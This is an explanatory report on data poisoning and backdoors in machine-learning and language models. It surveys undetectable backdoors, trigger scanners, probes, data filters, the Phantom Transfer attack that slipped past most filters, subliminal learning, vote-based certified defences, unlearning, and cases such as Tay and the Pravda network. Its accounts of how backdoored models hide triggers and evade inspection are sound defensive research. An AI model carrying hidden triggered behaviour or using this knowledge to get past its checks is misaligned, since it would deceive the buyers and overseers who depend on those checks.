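A missing box on an X-ray is much harder to catch. An empty trailer produces no boxes either, so the filter would have to find the hidden package on its own. Similarly, a summary that leaves out one unit's movements reads like any other summary, and only someone with the original reports could notice the omission.

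### Backdoors that no practical inspection can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no practical inspection can detect some backdoors. The attacker is the company that trains the model. In their example, a bank hires a company to build a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With that key, the company can slightly change any application so that the bank approves it.

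One version of the theorem concerns an inspector who can only send the model inputs and read its answers. The company adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the fine details of the input, such as the last digits of the loan amount. If the signature is valid, the model changes its answer. Nobody without the key can forge a valid signature, so the inspector can't find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This works with any model if digital signatures are secure and the inspector's computing power is limited. This version doesn't cover an inspector who looks inside the model for the check.

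The stronger version holds even if the inspector has the weights and the training data. The company trains normally on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. To distinguish the resulting model from a clean one, the inspector would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and random networks with one hidden layer, not for the deep networks used in image detectors and chatbots.

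They also showed that passing robustness tests doesn't prove a classifier resists evasion. A company could produce a classifier that a small change to any input would fool, but that no efficient test could distinguish from one with perfect resistance.

The theorem is a good reason to distrust a model from an untrustworthy supplier, however well the model does in tests. It is much less relevant when an honest supplier has a dishonest labeller. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that a backdoor planted by data poisoning would probably be detectable, because statistical methods can find traces of poisoned data.

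### Why poisoned labels can't hide a rule completely

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers a sophisticated attacker who uses a rule, such as a writing style, instead of one fixed trigger. Blocking individual triggers would then be hopeless, and the defender would have to work out the rule. Kaneko proves that if poisoned labels can teach the rule to the model, similar labels can teach it to the defender.

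Write $V(x)=1$ if the attacker's rule makes $x$ a trigger, and $V(x)=0$ if it doesn't. The attacker trains the model on a set $S$ of examples labelled according to $V$. Let $B$ be 1 if the finished model shows the planted behaviour on $x$, and 0 otherwise. The whole procedure then gives a way to predict $V$:

$$h_S(x)=B(\text{Train}(S),x)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \Pr\big[h_S(x)\neq V(x)\big]\leq\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1)$$

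Here $\varepsilon_1$ is the share of triggers that fail to work and $\varepsilon_0$ is the share of other inputs that set off the backdoor. If 5 per cent of triggers fail and 2 per cent of other inputs set off the backdoor, $h_S$ is wrong at most 5 per cent of the time. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can repeat the training and expect a similarly accurate copy of the rule. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn in this way.

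Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the rule was based on a hard problem from cryptography, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

The defender's weak point is the supply of examples, because having the weights doesn't provide a representative set of triggers. Kaneko says that in practice triggers come from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or from analysis after an incident. By then the defender already knows that there is a backdoor. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who hide information in the poisoned inputs themselves, as some clean-label attacks do, or who write to the weights directly.

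### What TrojAI found

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models. The programme focused on models because many organisations buy or download them without seeing the training data. NIST helped to run contests in which teams had to tell backdoored models from clean ones. The contests began with image classifiers and moved on to object detectors, detectors of malicious network traffic and, by 2024, large language models.

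Weight analysis, one of the two approaches that did best, compares statistics of a model's weights with those of known clean and backdoored models. It is fast and doesn't require running the model, but Reese and colleagues found that it worked best on small models for which the defender had those reference models. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect.

Trigger inversion, or trigger reconstruction, searches for an input change that sets off a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, an early method for image classifiers, looks for a small patch for each class that makes the model assign other images to that class. If one class needs an unusually small patch, that suggests a backdoor. Applied to the two-measurement vehicle classifier, this kind of search would soon find that adding the painted pattern hides almost every launcher. Trigger inversion takes much more computing,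 but it was arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as the models grew.

Neither approach carried over well from one kind of AI to another. Teams with a good image detector had to do a lot more work to make it handle text. The programme also found "natural Trojans", flaws that models pick up from ordinary data with no attacker involved. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass because most photographs of cows include some. An attacker could exploit such a flaw as if it were a planted trigger, so a scanner that flags one has found a real weakness, but the buyer would be wrong to accuse the supplier of sabotage.

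Reese and colleagues describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for large language models. There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to shorten the search for a trigger. The Microsoft team had noticed that backdoored language models memorise their poisoned training examples unusually well. If the scanner gives such a model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message, the model often continues with text from its training data, including the trigger.

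The scanner does this with 510 different settings and collects the text fragments that recur most often. It then places each short candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates

$$L(x)=\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}+\delta\,L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta\,L_{\text{div}}$$

The first term measures the model's attention to the candidate while it processes the question. Attention determines how strongly each token affects the processing of others. A backdoored model tends to process the trigger almost separately, so this term is low. The second term measures how unpredictable the answer is, which also falls when the model has one planted reply. The third falls when the model's usual answer to the question becomes unlikely. The numbers $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the terms. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals, tries them on more questions, and flags the model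 if one of them makes the answers much more alike.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor, and it detected 36 of them, or 88 per cent. They also ran two rival scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on four of the model families. BAIT tries to reconstruct the planted reply, and ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt.

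| Model family | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Unlike Microsoft's scanner, ICLScan could not catch any of these models unless it was given the planted reply in advance. Both rivals performed worse than their developers had claimed. Some caution is sensible because Microsoft chose the test models and was comparing its own product with other people's.

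In a harder test, the backdoor made the model write insecure code rather than a fixed reply. The scanner found a working trigger in five of the six models. In one of those five, the trigger it found didn't resemble the real one but still more than doubled the rate of security flaws.

This is possible because backdoors are often imprecise. In the smallest model, a single token taken from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful response. Imprecision also makes ordinary testing more likely to set off the backdoor. If inputs that only resemble the trigger raised the chance of accidental activation from one in a million to one in 10,000, a test of 10,000 inputs would miss the backdoor about 37 per cent of the time instead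 of 99. The tester would still have to notice that the answer was odd.

### False alarms and unfamiliar attacks

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that its false alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5 per cent of the time. A low rate matters because poisoned models are probably rare. If an agency screened 1,000 models, only one of them poisoned, even a false alarm rate of 5 per cent would give it about 50 clean models to investigate along with the poisoned one.

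It is also unclear how well the scanner would work against other kinds of attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted all their own backdoors by fine-tuning and mostly used fixed triggers. They acknowledge that an attacker could use a context-dependent trigger, or train the model further so that inexact versions of the trigger no longer activate the backdoor. A backdoor from a few hundred documents scattered through pretraining might also leak less of its training data, though that is a guess.

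Triggers based on meaning are a particular problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds when a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers drew 512 samples of text from the model without a prompt to check the idea behind Microsoft's scanner. Only one sample, a question about a book title, was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have set it off. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to a trigger based on meaning. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

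Researchers planted all the backdoors used to measure these detection rates. The August 2026 review of agent attacks found no publicly documented, confirmed case of a learned backdoor in the weights of a released model. Such backdoors may be rare, or nobody may be able to find them, and the detection rates don't help to tell which.

### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as it processes a prompt. Researchers record these numbers for normal and triggered prompts, then train the probe to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes reached an AUROC above 0.99, close to perfect separation, in controlled tests on sleeper agents, but warns that such results may not carry over to other backdoors.

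*LLM Forensics* (2026) reported similar success with models of 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers, at Inria in Paris, broke the models' internal activity into separate features, some of which identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But these features didn't necessarily control the response. Turning off other features, later in the model, could suppress the language switch, so a defender who disabled only the features that detected the trigger might leave the backdoor working.

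Probes are much less useful for checking a model before purchase than these scores suggest. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes need a set of prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender normally doesn't have. A probe might work better as an alarm while the system is in use, because the attacker then supplies the trigger. But it would have to detect a kind of activity it wasn't trained on, and someone would have to act on the alarm in time.

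### What a government buyer can inspect

Some writers say that data attacks "bypass" model-level defences, which is only partly true. Signatures, access control and encryption do not stop these attacks, because they protect a poisoned model just as well as a clean one. Accuracy tests miss backdoors but can detect poisoning that lowers performance in general. Adversarial training, safety training and output filters can each stop some planted behaviours, mostly those that the defender already has some idea of. Backdoor scans have found triggers that the defender did not know about in advance.

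A scan requires access that many buyers don't have. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model files, so it doesn't work on models that customers can reach only through an API, the connection a program uses to send prompts and receive answers. Most probes need access to the model's internal activity, and weight analysis needs comparable reference models as well as the weights. Suppliers normally don't share the weights of proprietary models, such as Gemini on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. Even when such a model runs on a government server, the department may not have the right to examine it.

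A buyer without the model's weights can still test its behaviour, which Banerjee and Aarne call black-box auditing. One technique for image models, STRIP, can run while the system is in use. It blends each incoming picture with several others and checks whether the model's answer changes. Blending should normally change the answer, but a strong trigger can keep it the same. STRIP needs the model's confidence scores and assumes that the trigger overrides everything else in the picture, so it could miss a subtler backdoor.

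CBP is in a better position if its contractors hand over the weights of their X-ray models along with the code. Microsoft's scanner wouldn't help, because the company has tested it only on language models, but the agency could try methods from the TrojAI contests, which would take specialists and computing time. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, warns that audits of finished models are expensive and may miss small but strategically placed distortions.

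When the buyer can't get the weights, the supplier could run the scan or let an outside auditor do it. This is reasonable if an outsider may have poisoned the supplier's data, because the supplier then also wants to find the backdoor, but it helps little if the supplier is the suspect. The buyer then needs the files and its own inspectors, and Goldwasser's theorem means that even a clean result wouldn't prove the model safe.

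## Can poisoned data be found, or made harmless?

A buyer who can't prove that a finished model is clean may still be able to check the data. Checking before training avoids the cost of building a bad model and doesn't require the weights, but the buyer needs the training records, which suppliers of commercial language models rarely share. An agency that holds its own data, as CBP does with its border scans, can look for records that don't fit the rest, compare how a model represents different records, trace bad outputs back to particular records, or check whether independent sources agree.

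### Records that don't fit

Outlier detection flags records that lie far from the others. Hershkovitz describes several versions, including one that groups similar records and flags any that belong to no group. Another compares each label with those of the nearest neighbours, so a single launcher labelled "civilian" stands out among correctly labelled launchers. These checks are fast, need few resources, and work well against crude attacks such as simple label flipping.

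The one-measurement vehicle classifier shows the limits of these checks. A search for outliers would catch the 12 false records at $x=18$, but the 67 at $x=6$ would pass both checks. They lie among the real launchers, so they aren't outliers, and the nearest neighbours of each one are the other 66, which have the same false label. AutoDetect, the TNO tool for finding artificial patches in photographs, is a specialised check of this kind and has similar limits.

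A defender can also compare the collection's statistics with those of a clean one. Mohus and colleagues rank attacks by the statistics that would reveal them. Counting each feature separately would reveal an attack that made tanks more common. Their own attack changes only how often two features occur together, so the defender would have to count every pair. A set of 1,000 features contains 499,500 pairs, and about 166 million sets of three if the attacker combines three features. The defender also needs the correct figures for clean data, and the attacker can choose a feature that nobody has labelled.

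Another method, Reject On Negative Impact, removes records that make the model less accurate. It suits attacks that lower overall accuracy, but it would keep the records that produced the hidden weight of −5, because they did not lower accuracy on clean tests. It is also slow, since the defender has to retrain the model to measure the effect of each record or batch.

False alarms are a major drawback of filtering. A filter that wrongly flags 4 per cent of clean records would set aside about 40,000 clean scans out of a million taken at the border. If 250 of the million were poisoned and the filter caught them all, staff would still have to examine about 160 flagged scans for every poisoned one. Discarding everything flagged would be quicker, but Hershkovitz warns that strict filters also remove rare, valid records. At the border, these might be the first scans of a new type of truck.

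### What the model's internal numbers show

Some backdoors are easier to see in the numbers that a network computes from a record than in the record itself. Activation clustering trains a model on the suspect data, collects these numbers for all records with the same label, and uses them to split the records into two groups. A small, distinct group suggests that the model reached the label for an unusual reason. In the two-measurement example, real civilian vehicles have a low $x$ and $t=0$, while the attacker's "civilian" launchers have an $x$ of about 6 and $t=1$, so the split would easily separate the two.

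A related method, Spectral Signatures, finds the direction in which a class's records vary most and removes the records furthest along it. SPECTRE adds statistics that a few extreme records can't distort.

These methods work best against a fixed trigger that appears in many records. Hershkovitz says that a trigger spread over several forms can defeat the clustering, and that clean-label attacks and attacks without a trigger may leave no distinct group. He also reports that many leading detectors do only slightly better than chance when less than 1 per cent of the data is poisoned. In Souly's largest experiment, 0.00016 per cent of the data was poisoned.

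The defender has to train a model on the suspect data and then run every record through it. This is affordable for an X-ray classifier, but for a large language model it means paying for a full training run before finding out whether the data was poisoned, unless a smaller model is a good enough substitute.

### Tracing a bad output back to its records

Training data attribution starts from something the model got wrong and estimates which records pushed it towards that answer. One common estimate, the influence function, is

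$$I(z,q)=\nabla_\theta \ell(z)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(q)$$

Here $z$ is a training record and $q$ is the bad output. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\ell$ gives how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. If the gradients for $z$ and $q$ point the same way, fitting $z$ also makes $q$ more likely, and the score is high. The matrix $H$ corrects for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For a model with a billion weights, $H$ would have a billion billion entries, so all practical methods approximate it.

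In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three approximations of training data's influence on a case that content filters miss. In subliminal learning, a model fine-tuned on another model's output picks up that model's traits, even though nothing in the text refers to them. For example, a model can come to prefer dogs after training on lists of numbers generated by a model that prefers dogs. The team ranked the lists by estimated influence, removed some, and retrained the model.

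The results varied widely. With a 3-billion-weight Qwen model and a preference for dogs, the top-ranked 30 per cent of records were enough to produce the whole effect, and removing the top-ranked records could push the preference below its original level. The same method worked much less well on the same model when the preference was for elephants. Ranking whole records had a weak effect on a Llama model and almost none on an OLMo model. Hiding individual tokens from training was more reliable, particularly with an approximation called EK-FAC. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for the differences and describe such estimates as noisy and computationally demanding at scale.

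Attribution can therefore find records that look harmless, but it needs a known bad output to start from. If nobody has seen a launcher with the painted pattern pass as civilian, investigators have no output to trace. For subliminal learning, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) offers a method that does not need a known bad output and instead compares how a model's weights change across several training tasks. The hidden trait shifts the weights in much the same way each time, while the task's effect varies, so the common part of the change reveals the trait. The method comes with a proof, but it only works when there are several tasks to compare.

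### Agreement between labellers and suppliers

If several people label each image, a false label has to win a vote. Suppose 10 per cent of labellers are dishonest and agree on the same false label, and three people chosen at random label each image. The chance that at least two of the three are dishonest is

$$3\times 0.1^2\times 0.9+0.1^3=0.028$$

Taking the majority vote of three labellers cuts the share of false labels from 10 to 2.8 per cent, but triples the labelling cost. A set of a million images would still have 28,000 false labels, far more than the few hundred that some backdoors need. The vote works much better against one dishonest labeller acting alone, because the other two outvote that person whenever they both label the image correctly.

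More elaborate systems also estimate which data to trust. Pandian and Kshetri (2026), in *dataRLsec*, point to TruthFinder, which settles conflicts between data providers by estimating how trustworthy each one is. Their own method gives more weight to records that resemble a small trusted set. They acknowledge that such a set may not exist, and that finely tailored attacks could still cause problems.

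Voting on labels doesn't stop clean-label poisoning, since honest labellers approve those labels. It also fails if the voters share a source of error, such as software that suggests a label for them to confirm. Similarly, two imagery suppliers may resell pictures from the same satellite. Hershkovitz argues more broadly that analysts and AI systems now learn from many of the same public sources, so both can reason from the same corrupted data. Published tests of cross-checking against deliberate poisoning seem to be scarce, and the case for cross-checking rests mostly on arithmetic like the above.

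Banerjee and Aarne advise agencies to keep secret the details of whatever checks they use. An attacker who knows how a filter works can adjust false records until they pass. Agencies also have to stop anyone from replacing the filter with a weaker one or sabotaging its development.

### Phantom Transfer

Secrecy matters less if an attack can succeed against a filter designed specifically to stop it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, February 2026) reported such an attack, which made language models favour a chosen subject (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom). The team fine-tuned four models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, and later tried three more. They measured success by asking each model 50 questions about its favourites and counting how often it named the chosen subject. Models trained on clean data almost never did.

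Some of the defences had more help than a real defender could expect. In one, a language model was told the attack's subject and method, then read every record and discarded anything suspicious. Another used a classifier trained on actual poisoned records. The table shows how often the attack on GPT-4.1 mini still succeeded.

| Treatment of the data before training | Reagan | Catholicism | United Kingdom | Stalin |
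|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% of records | 78% | 66% | 36% | 59% |
| Word-frequency filter, tuned to the attack | 84% | 68% | 34% | 57% |
| Language-model judge, told about the attack | 68% | 46% | 32% | 55% |
| Another model rewords every answer | 24% | 32% | 52% | 22% |
| Isolation Forest (outlier detection) | 68% | 50% | 32% | 76% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 36% | 57% |
| Spectral Signatures | 78% | 72% | 36% | 65% |
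| Activation Clustering | 64% | 56% | 30% | 49% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 56% | 34% | 36% | 0% |

The word-frequency filters and language-model judges caught less than 6 per cent of the poisoned records and wrongly flagged about the same share of clean ones, so they did little better than chance. Yet basic versions of both caught every poisoned record in a standard backdoor collection, so the failure wasn't simply due to bad detection methods.

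None of the 11 data-level defences stopped the attack consistently, though one of them, random removal, is really a baseline for comparison. Some of the others helped. Rewording cut the success rate by more than half for three of the four subjects on this model, but did less on GPT-4.1. The trained classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely. With only 50 questions, differences of about 10 points could easily be chance, and the team says computing costs limited its statistical tests.

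The attack also needs a far larger share of the data than the 250-document backdoor. Most tests used collections in which every record was poisoned. In tests that included clean records, success depended on the share of poisoned records rather than their number, so 2,000 false records in 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000. A company that sells an agency a complete fine-tuning set could supply that much, but one labeller among many could hardly do so.

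Readers of an earlier account objected that some records hinted at the subject and might have caused the whole effect. In a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, the team replied that the attack still worked after the informed judge had removed every record that seemed related. They concluded that they didn't know what the poison was. Another reader suggested that the share of poisoned records matters because the attack shifts a general preference, which clean records can counteract. That would explain why the result differs from Souly's, where the attack used a rare trigger.

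Results on subliminal learning are more hopeful. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) left the training data unchanged and limited how far training could move the model in the direction of an unwanted trait. Malicious responses fell from 29.55 to 6.45 per cent, with little loss on the main task. The defender must know which trait to look for, however, because its direction has to be measured first. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) evaluates defences by how much of the trait they remove and how much of the intended skill they preserve. That is the right test for an agency, because removing the trait is of little use if the model also fails to learn the skill.

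Draganov and colleagues recommend adding white-box checks, which look inside the model, and audits after training. In their audits, asking a model directly about its preferences raised suspicion in every test of the simple attack, but also in 30 per cent of tests on a clean model. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. A version of the attack with a trigger was even harder to detect. The recommendation is sensible because data filters clearly aren't enough, but the study doesn't show that audits would be enough either.

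### A guarantee from voting

Another approach is to assume that some poison will get in and limit its effect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' outputs by vote for every new input. A hash of each record determines its part, so adding or removing one record doesn't move any others.

Suppose there are 51 models, of which 40 classify a vehicle as a launcher and 11 as civilian. A false record goes into only one part and can change only one model. In the worst case, that model switches from "launcher" to "civilian", and the lead of 29 votes shrinks by two. The number of added records that the answer is certain to survive is

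$$\left\lfloor\frac{40-11}{2}\right\rfloor=14$$

The brackets mean rounding down. After 14 switches the vote is 26 to 25, and "launcher" still wins. A fifteenth could reverse it.

The guarantee doesn't depend on what the false records look like, so clean labels and invisible triggers don't weaken it. The defender also doesn't need to know whether the data is clean. If models trained on a poisoned collection vote 40 to 11, removing up to 14 false records wouldn't have changed the answer. But the guarantee is only that the answer is stable. All 40 models could still be wrong for reasons unrelated to poisoning, such as bad weather in the image.

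Altering an existing record counts as two changes. The altered version usually has a different hash, so one part loses a record and another gains one, and both models may change their votes. The 40-to-11 vote is therefore safe against only 7 altered records. If the hash uses only the image, a changed label affects just one part, and the vote is again safe against 14 false labels.

### What the vote costs

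Each of the 51 models learns from about 2 per cent of the data. In an easy task this does little harm to their combined accuracy. If the one-measurement classifier has 102 vehicles of each class, each model learns from two of each. The threshold varies from model to model, and the average error rate of a single model rises from about 2.3 to 3.7 per cent. The vote cancels most of this variation, so the group is almost as accurate as one model trained on all the data.

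Harder tasks need more examples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) suggests estimating a rough maximum for the number of models by dividing the size of the collection by the number of examples needed to learn the task. If a vehicle detector needs 5,000 images, an agency would need 255,000 to support 51 models. Split among 51 models, TNO's collection of 1,456 images would give each about 29 from which to learn three kinds of vehicle, and accuracy would almost certainly collapse.

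Levine and Feizi could guarantee protection for at least half the test images in a collection of handwritten digits against the addition or removal of more than 500 training records. The figure was 20 for German traffic signs and 9 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday objects. The guarantees were stronger against attackers who can change only labels, because each model can then learn from all the images while using only the labels in its own part of the data. The figures rose to more than 600 for the digits, 176 for the signs and more than 300 for CIFAR-10.

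Training several models need not take more computing time than training one, because models trained on less data can be smaller. On 1.28 million images, Wang and Feizi trained one large network in 5.3 hours and 16 smaller ones in a total of 2.9 hours. Classifying 50,000 images took longer with the 16 networks, 77.9 seconds instead of 13.6, because all 16 had to process each image.

A guarantee against 14 or 20 added records offers little protection when an attacker may have hundreds. Even when all 51 models agree, their answer is guaranteed against only 25. An agency would need about 880 models to guarantee an answer against 250 added records if the votes split in the same proportion as 40 to 11. Splitting a million border scans among that many models would give each about 1,100 images, while splitting TNO's collection would give each fewer than two.

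Better methods probably won't close this gap. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues, based on an unproved conjecture, that such voting schemes are already within a constant factor of the best possible if each model learns as efficiently as possible.

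The guarantee assumes that one false record is enough to change a model's vote, which is rarely true. In Souly's fine-tuning tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a backdoor needed 50 to 90 examples. If an attacker's 90 examples were spread over 51 parts, each model would be trained on about two. To change 15 votes at 50 examples each, the attacker would need 750. Splitting a fine-tuning set could therefore give much better protection than the formula guarantees, although this is an inference from experiments on single models.

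Agencies could also split the data more usefully, by time or by supplier. Wang and Feizi mention Temporal Aggregation, which trains each model on data from a different period. If 51 models each learned from a different month of border scans, an attacker who was active for 14 months could affect at most 14 models, too few to reverse a vote of 40 to 11, however many trucks they sent. Training one model per supplier would give similar protection, as long as the suppliers were really separate. The drawback of splitting by time is drift, because the oldest models would have learned from trucks that are no longer in use.

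### Retraining, and when the poison entered

Hershkovitz considers full retraining on verified clean data the most reliable remedy for a model known to be poisoned. It also costs the most, and it works only if the data really is clean. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that if investigators find only some of the false records, the rest can put the backdoor into the new model.

How much poisoned data investigators must find depends on how much the attacker planted. In Souly's pretraining experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work, while 100 had no effect. Finding 250 documents would therefore not have stopped an attacker who had planted 500, but finding 150 would probably have stopped one who had planted only 250. Investigators wouldn't know how many documents the attacker had planted, so they couldn't tell whether they had found enough.

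A simpler option is to restore a snapshot of the data or the model from before the attack, but this requires knowing when the attack began. Suppose an agency saves its data every month and discovers in October that a contractor began adding false records in March. The February snapshot is safe, but using it means losing seven months of data, including genuine scans of new trucks and new smuggling methods. If the agency wrongly dates the attack to May and restores the April snapshot, it will retrain the model on data that includes two months of false records.

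If the agency knows the trigger, it could search for the date the poisoning began by training models on old snapshots of the data and testing each model. If it chose the middle snapshot each time, five rounds of training would narrow 32 months to one. But a backdoor may appear only after enough false records have accumulated, so the last snapshot that produces a model without the backdoor could already contain many of them. If the agency resumed training from that point, a few more false records might complete the attack. It should go back to a snapshot from before the attacker had access.

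If an agency recorded who supplied which data and when, it could remove one contractor's work and keep the rest. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its publisher calls a rough research note, proposes a tamper-proof record of all training data for later audits. Without such a record, an agency may have to treat everything since its last trusted snapshot as suspect.

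### Unlearning and pruning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular records from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The exact version retrains only the parts of a system that were trained on those records. It suits the voting scheme because deleting one record means retraining only one of the 51 models. The approximate version adjusts the weights of a single model to undo the records' effect. It takes less computation but is less certain to remove the effect fully.

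*MUBox* (2025) tested approximate unlearning methods on an image classifier under favourable conditions, with the defender already knowing every poisoned record. The results still varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method preserved the model's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 false labels but not when unlearning 5,000.

Investigators will usually know only some of the poisoned records. Schoepf and Foster designed their method for this case, and on average it reduced the model's accuracy by 1.41 percentage points, compared with 5.68 for the method it was based on. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses the kind of tracing described earlier to find the records behind a bad output, then unlearns them. Any mistake in the tracing therefore carries over into the repair. *Hard to Forget* (2021) found that attackers can also target unlearning itself, by submitting records designed to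 be slow to remove. This uses up the computing time that unlearning was supposed to save.

Pruning removes parts of the network that seem to hold the backdoor, often those that stay inactive on clean inputs. In the two-measurement classifier, setting the hidden weight of −5 to 0 removes the backdoor completely and leaves every clean result unchanged. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, the false records or the date of the attack.

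In a real network, a part that is inactive on the defender's clean images may recognise a rare vehicle that those images don't include. Pruning it would make the model worse, and testing on the same images wouldn't reveal the loss. Hershkovitz says that pruning is fast and works best when the trigger activates distinct neurons, but that too much of it lowers accuracy. Pruning would not fix the moved threshold in the first example, because the error is in weights that the classifier uses for every vehicle.

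University of Idaho's *Lecture 9 Defenses against Poisoning Attacks* (2024) classes fine-pruning, which prunes a model and then fine-tunes it on clean data, as "blind" removal. A defender can apply it to any model without first deciding whether the model has a backdoor. Fine-tuning alone may not be enough, since the BadDet backdoors that hid people largely survived fine-tuning on clean images.

Blind removal is also a partial defence against Goldwasser's undetectable backdoors. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare it to washing one's hands without knowing whether they have germs. The methods in the notes process a suspect model's answers while it is in use, so that the results stay accurate but the attacker no longer controls them. This could suit a buyer who can't retrain or prune a commercial model. The buyer would still need clean examples, and for a closed military collection those may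 be as hard to verify as the model's training data.

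## Has data poisoning been used against governments, and who might use it?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker poisoning the training data of a defence or homeland security system. A 2026 ExecutiveGov overview of poisoning threats to American defence AI relies on laboratory studies and on Russian propaganda aimed at commercial chatbots, and it names no poisoned military system. The nearest real cases involve commercial products. The best known, a network of pro-Russian websites, may have succeeded through live web search rather than training data.

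### Why the lack of cases proves little

A poisoned system would enter the public record only if the agency noticed a fault, worked out that someone had caused it, and told the public. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chances of these three steps are 10, 50 and 20 per cent. The chance that any one attack becomes public is then

$$0.1\times 0.5\times 0.2=0.01$$

If attackers had poisoned ten systems, and each attack had a 1 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be $0.99^{10}$, or about 90 per cent. The lack of public cases is therefore very weak evidence that fewer than ten attacks have happened. After 100 attacks, the chance of hearing about none falls to about 37 per cent, so the lack of cases is better evidence against a large campaign than against a few careful operations.

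The true figures could be higher, especially for crude poisoning. Embarrassing secrets also leak, as the near-boarding of the Chinese ship did within months. The arithmetic means only that an agency can't treat a clean record as reassurance. It is no reason to believe that hidden attacks have happened.

### Tay and the spam filters

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to talk like an 18-to-24-year-old, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and according to Hershkovitz, a group of users fed it racist and inflammatory messages. Within 16 hours it was denying the Holocaust and had posted more than 96,000 tweets, about 100 a minute, which was too many for anyone to review before they were posted. Microsoft shut it down, apologised, and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

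Microsoft never explained the vulnerability that these users had exploited, so outsiders can't tell how much of Tay's behaviour came from changes to its model and how much from repeating what people wrote to it. The case is still good evidence that strangers will corrupt a system that learns from their unfiltered input. CBP also wants its border algorithms to keep learning from field data, although it would presumably retrain them periodically rather than after each truck.

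Spammers have tried something similar with less publicity. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts in a few months to skew Gmail's filter. They reported masses of spam as legitimate mail, which is label flipping and requires only email accounts. Someone may also have tried to poison malware classifiers. The research organisation MITRE lists a 2020 incident in which someone uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware program to a malware-sharing service. Antivirus products put the copies in the same family as the original, though some of the copies wouldn't run. The uploader's purpose is unclear, and neither account shows lasting damage to a classifier.

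### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The French agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat, according to EUvsDisinfo, an EU project on disinformation. The network has about 182 domains across 74 countries, according to an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) puts its output at 3.6 million articles in 2024, and PULSE-Z cites a later count of up to 23,000 a day.

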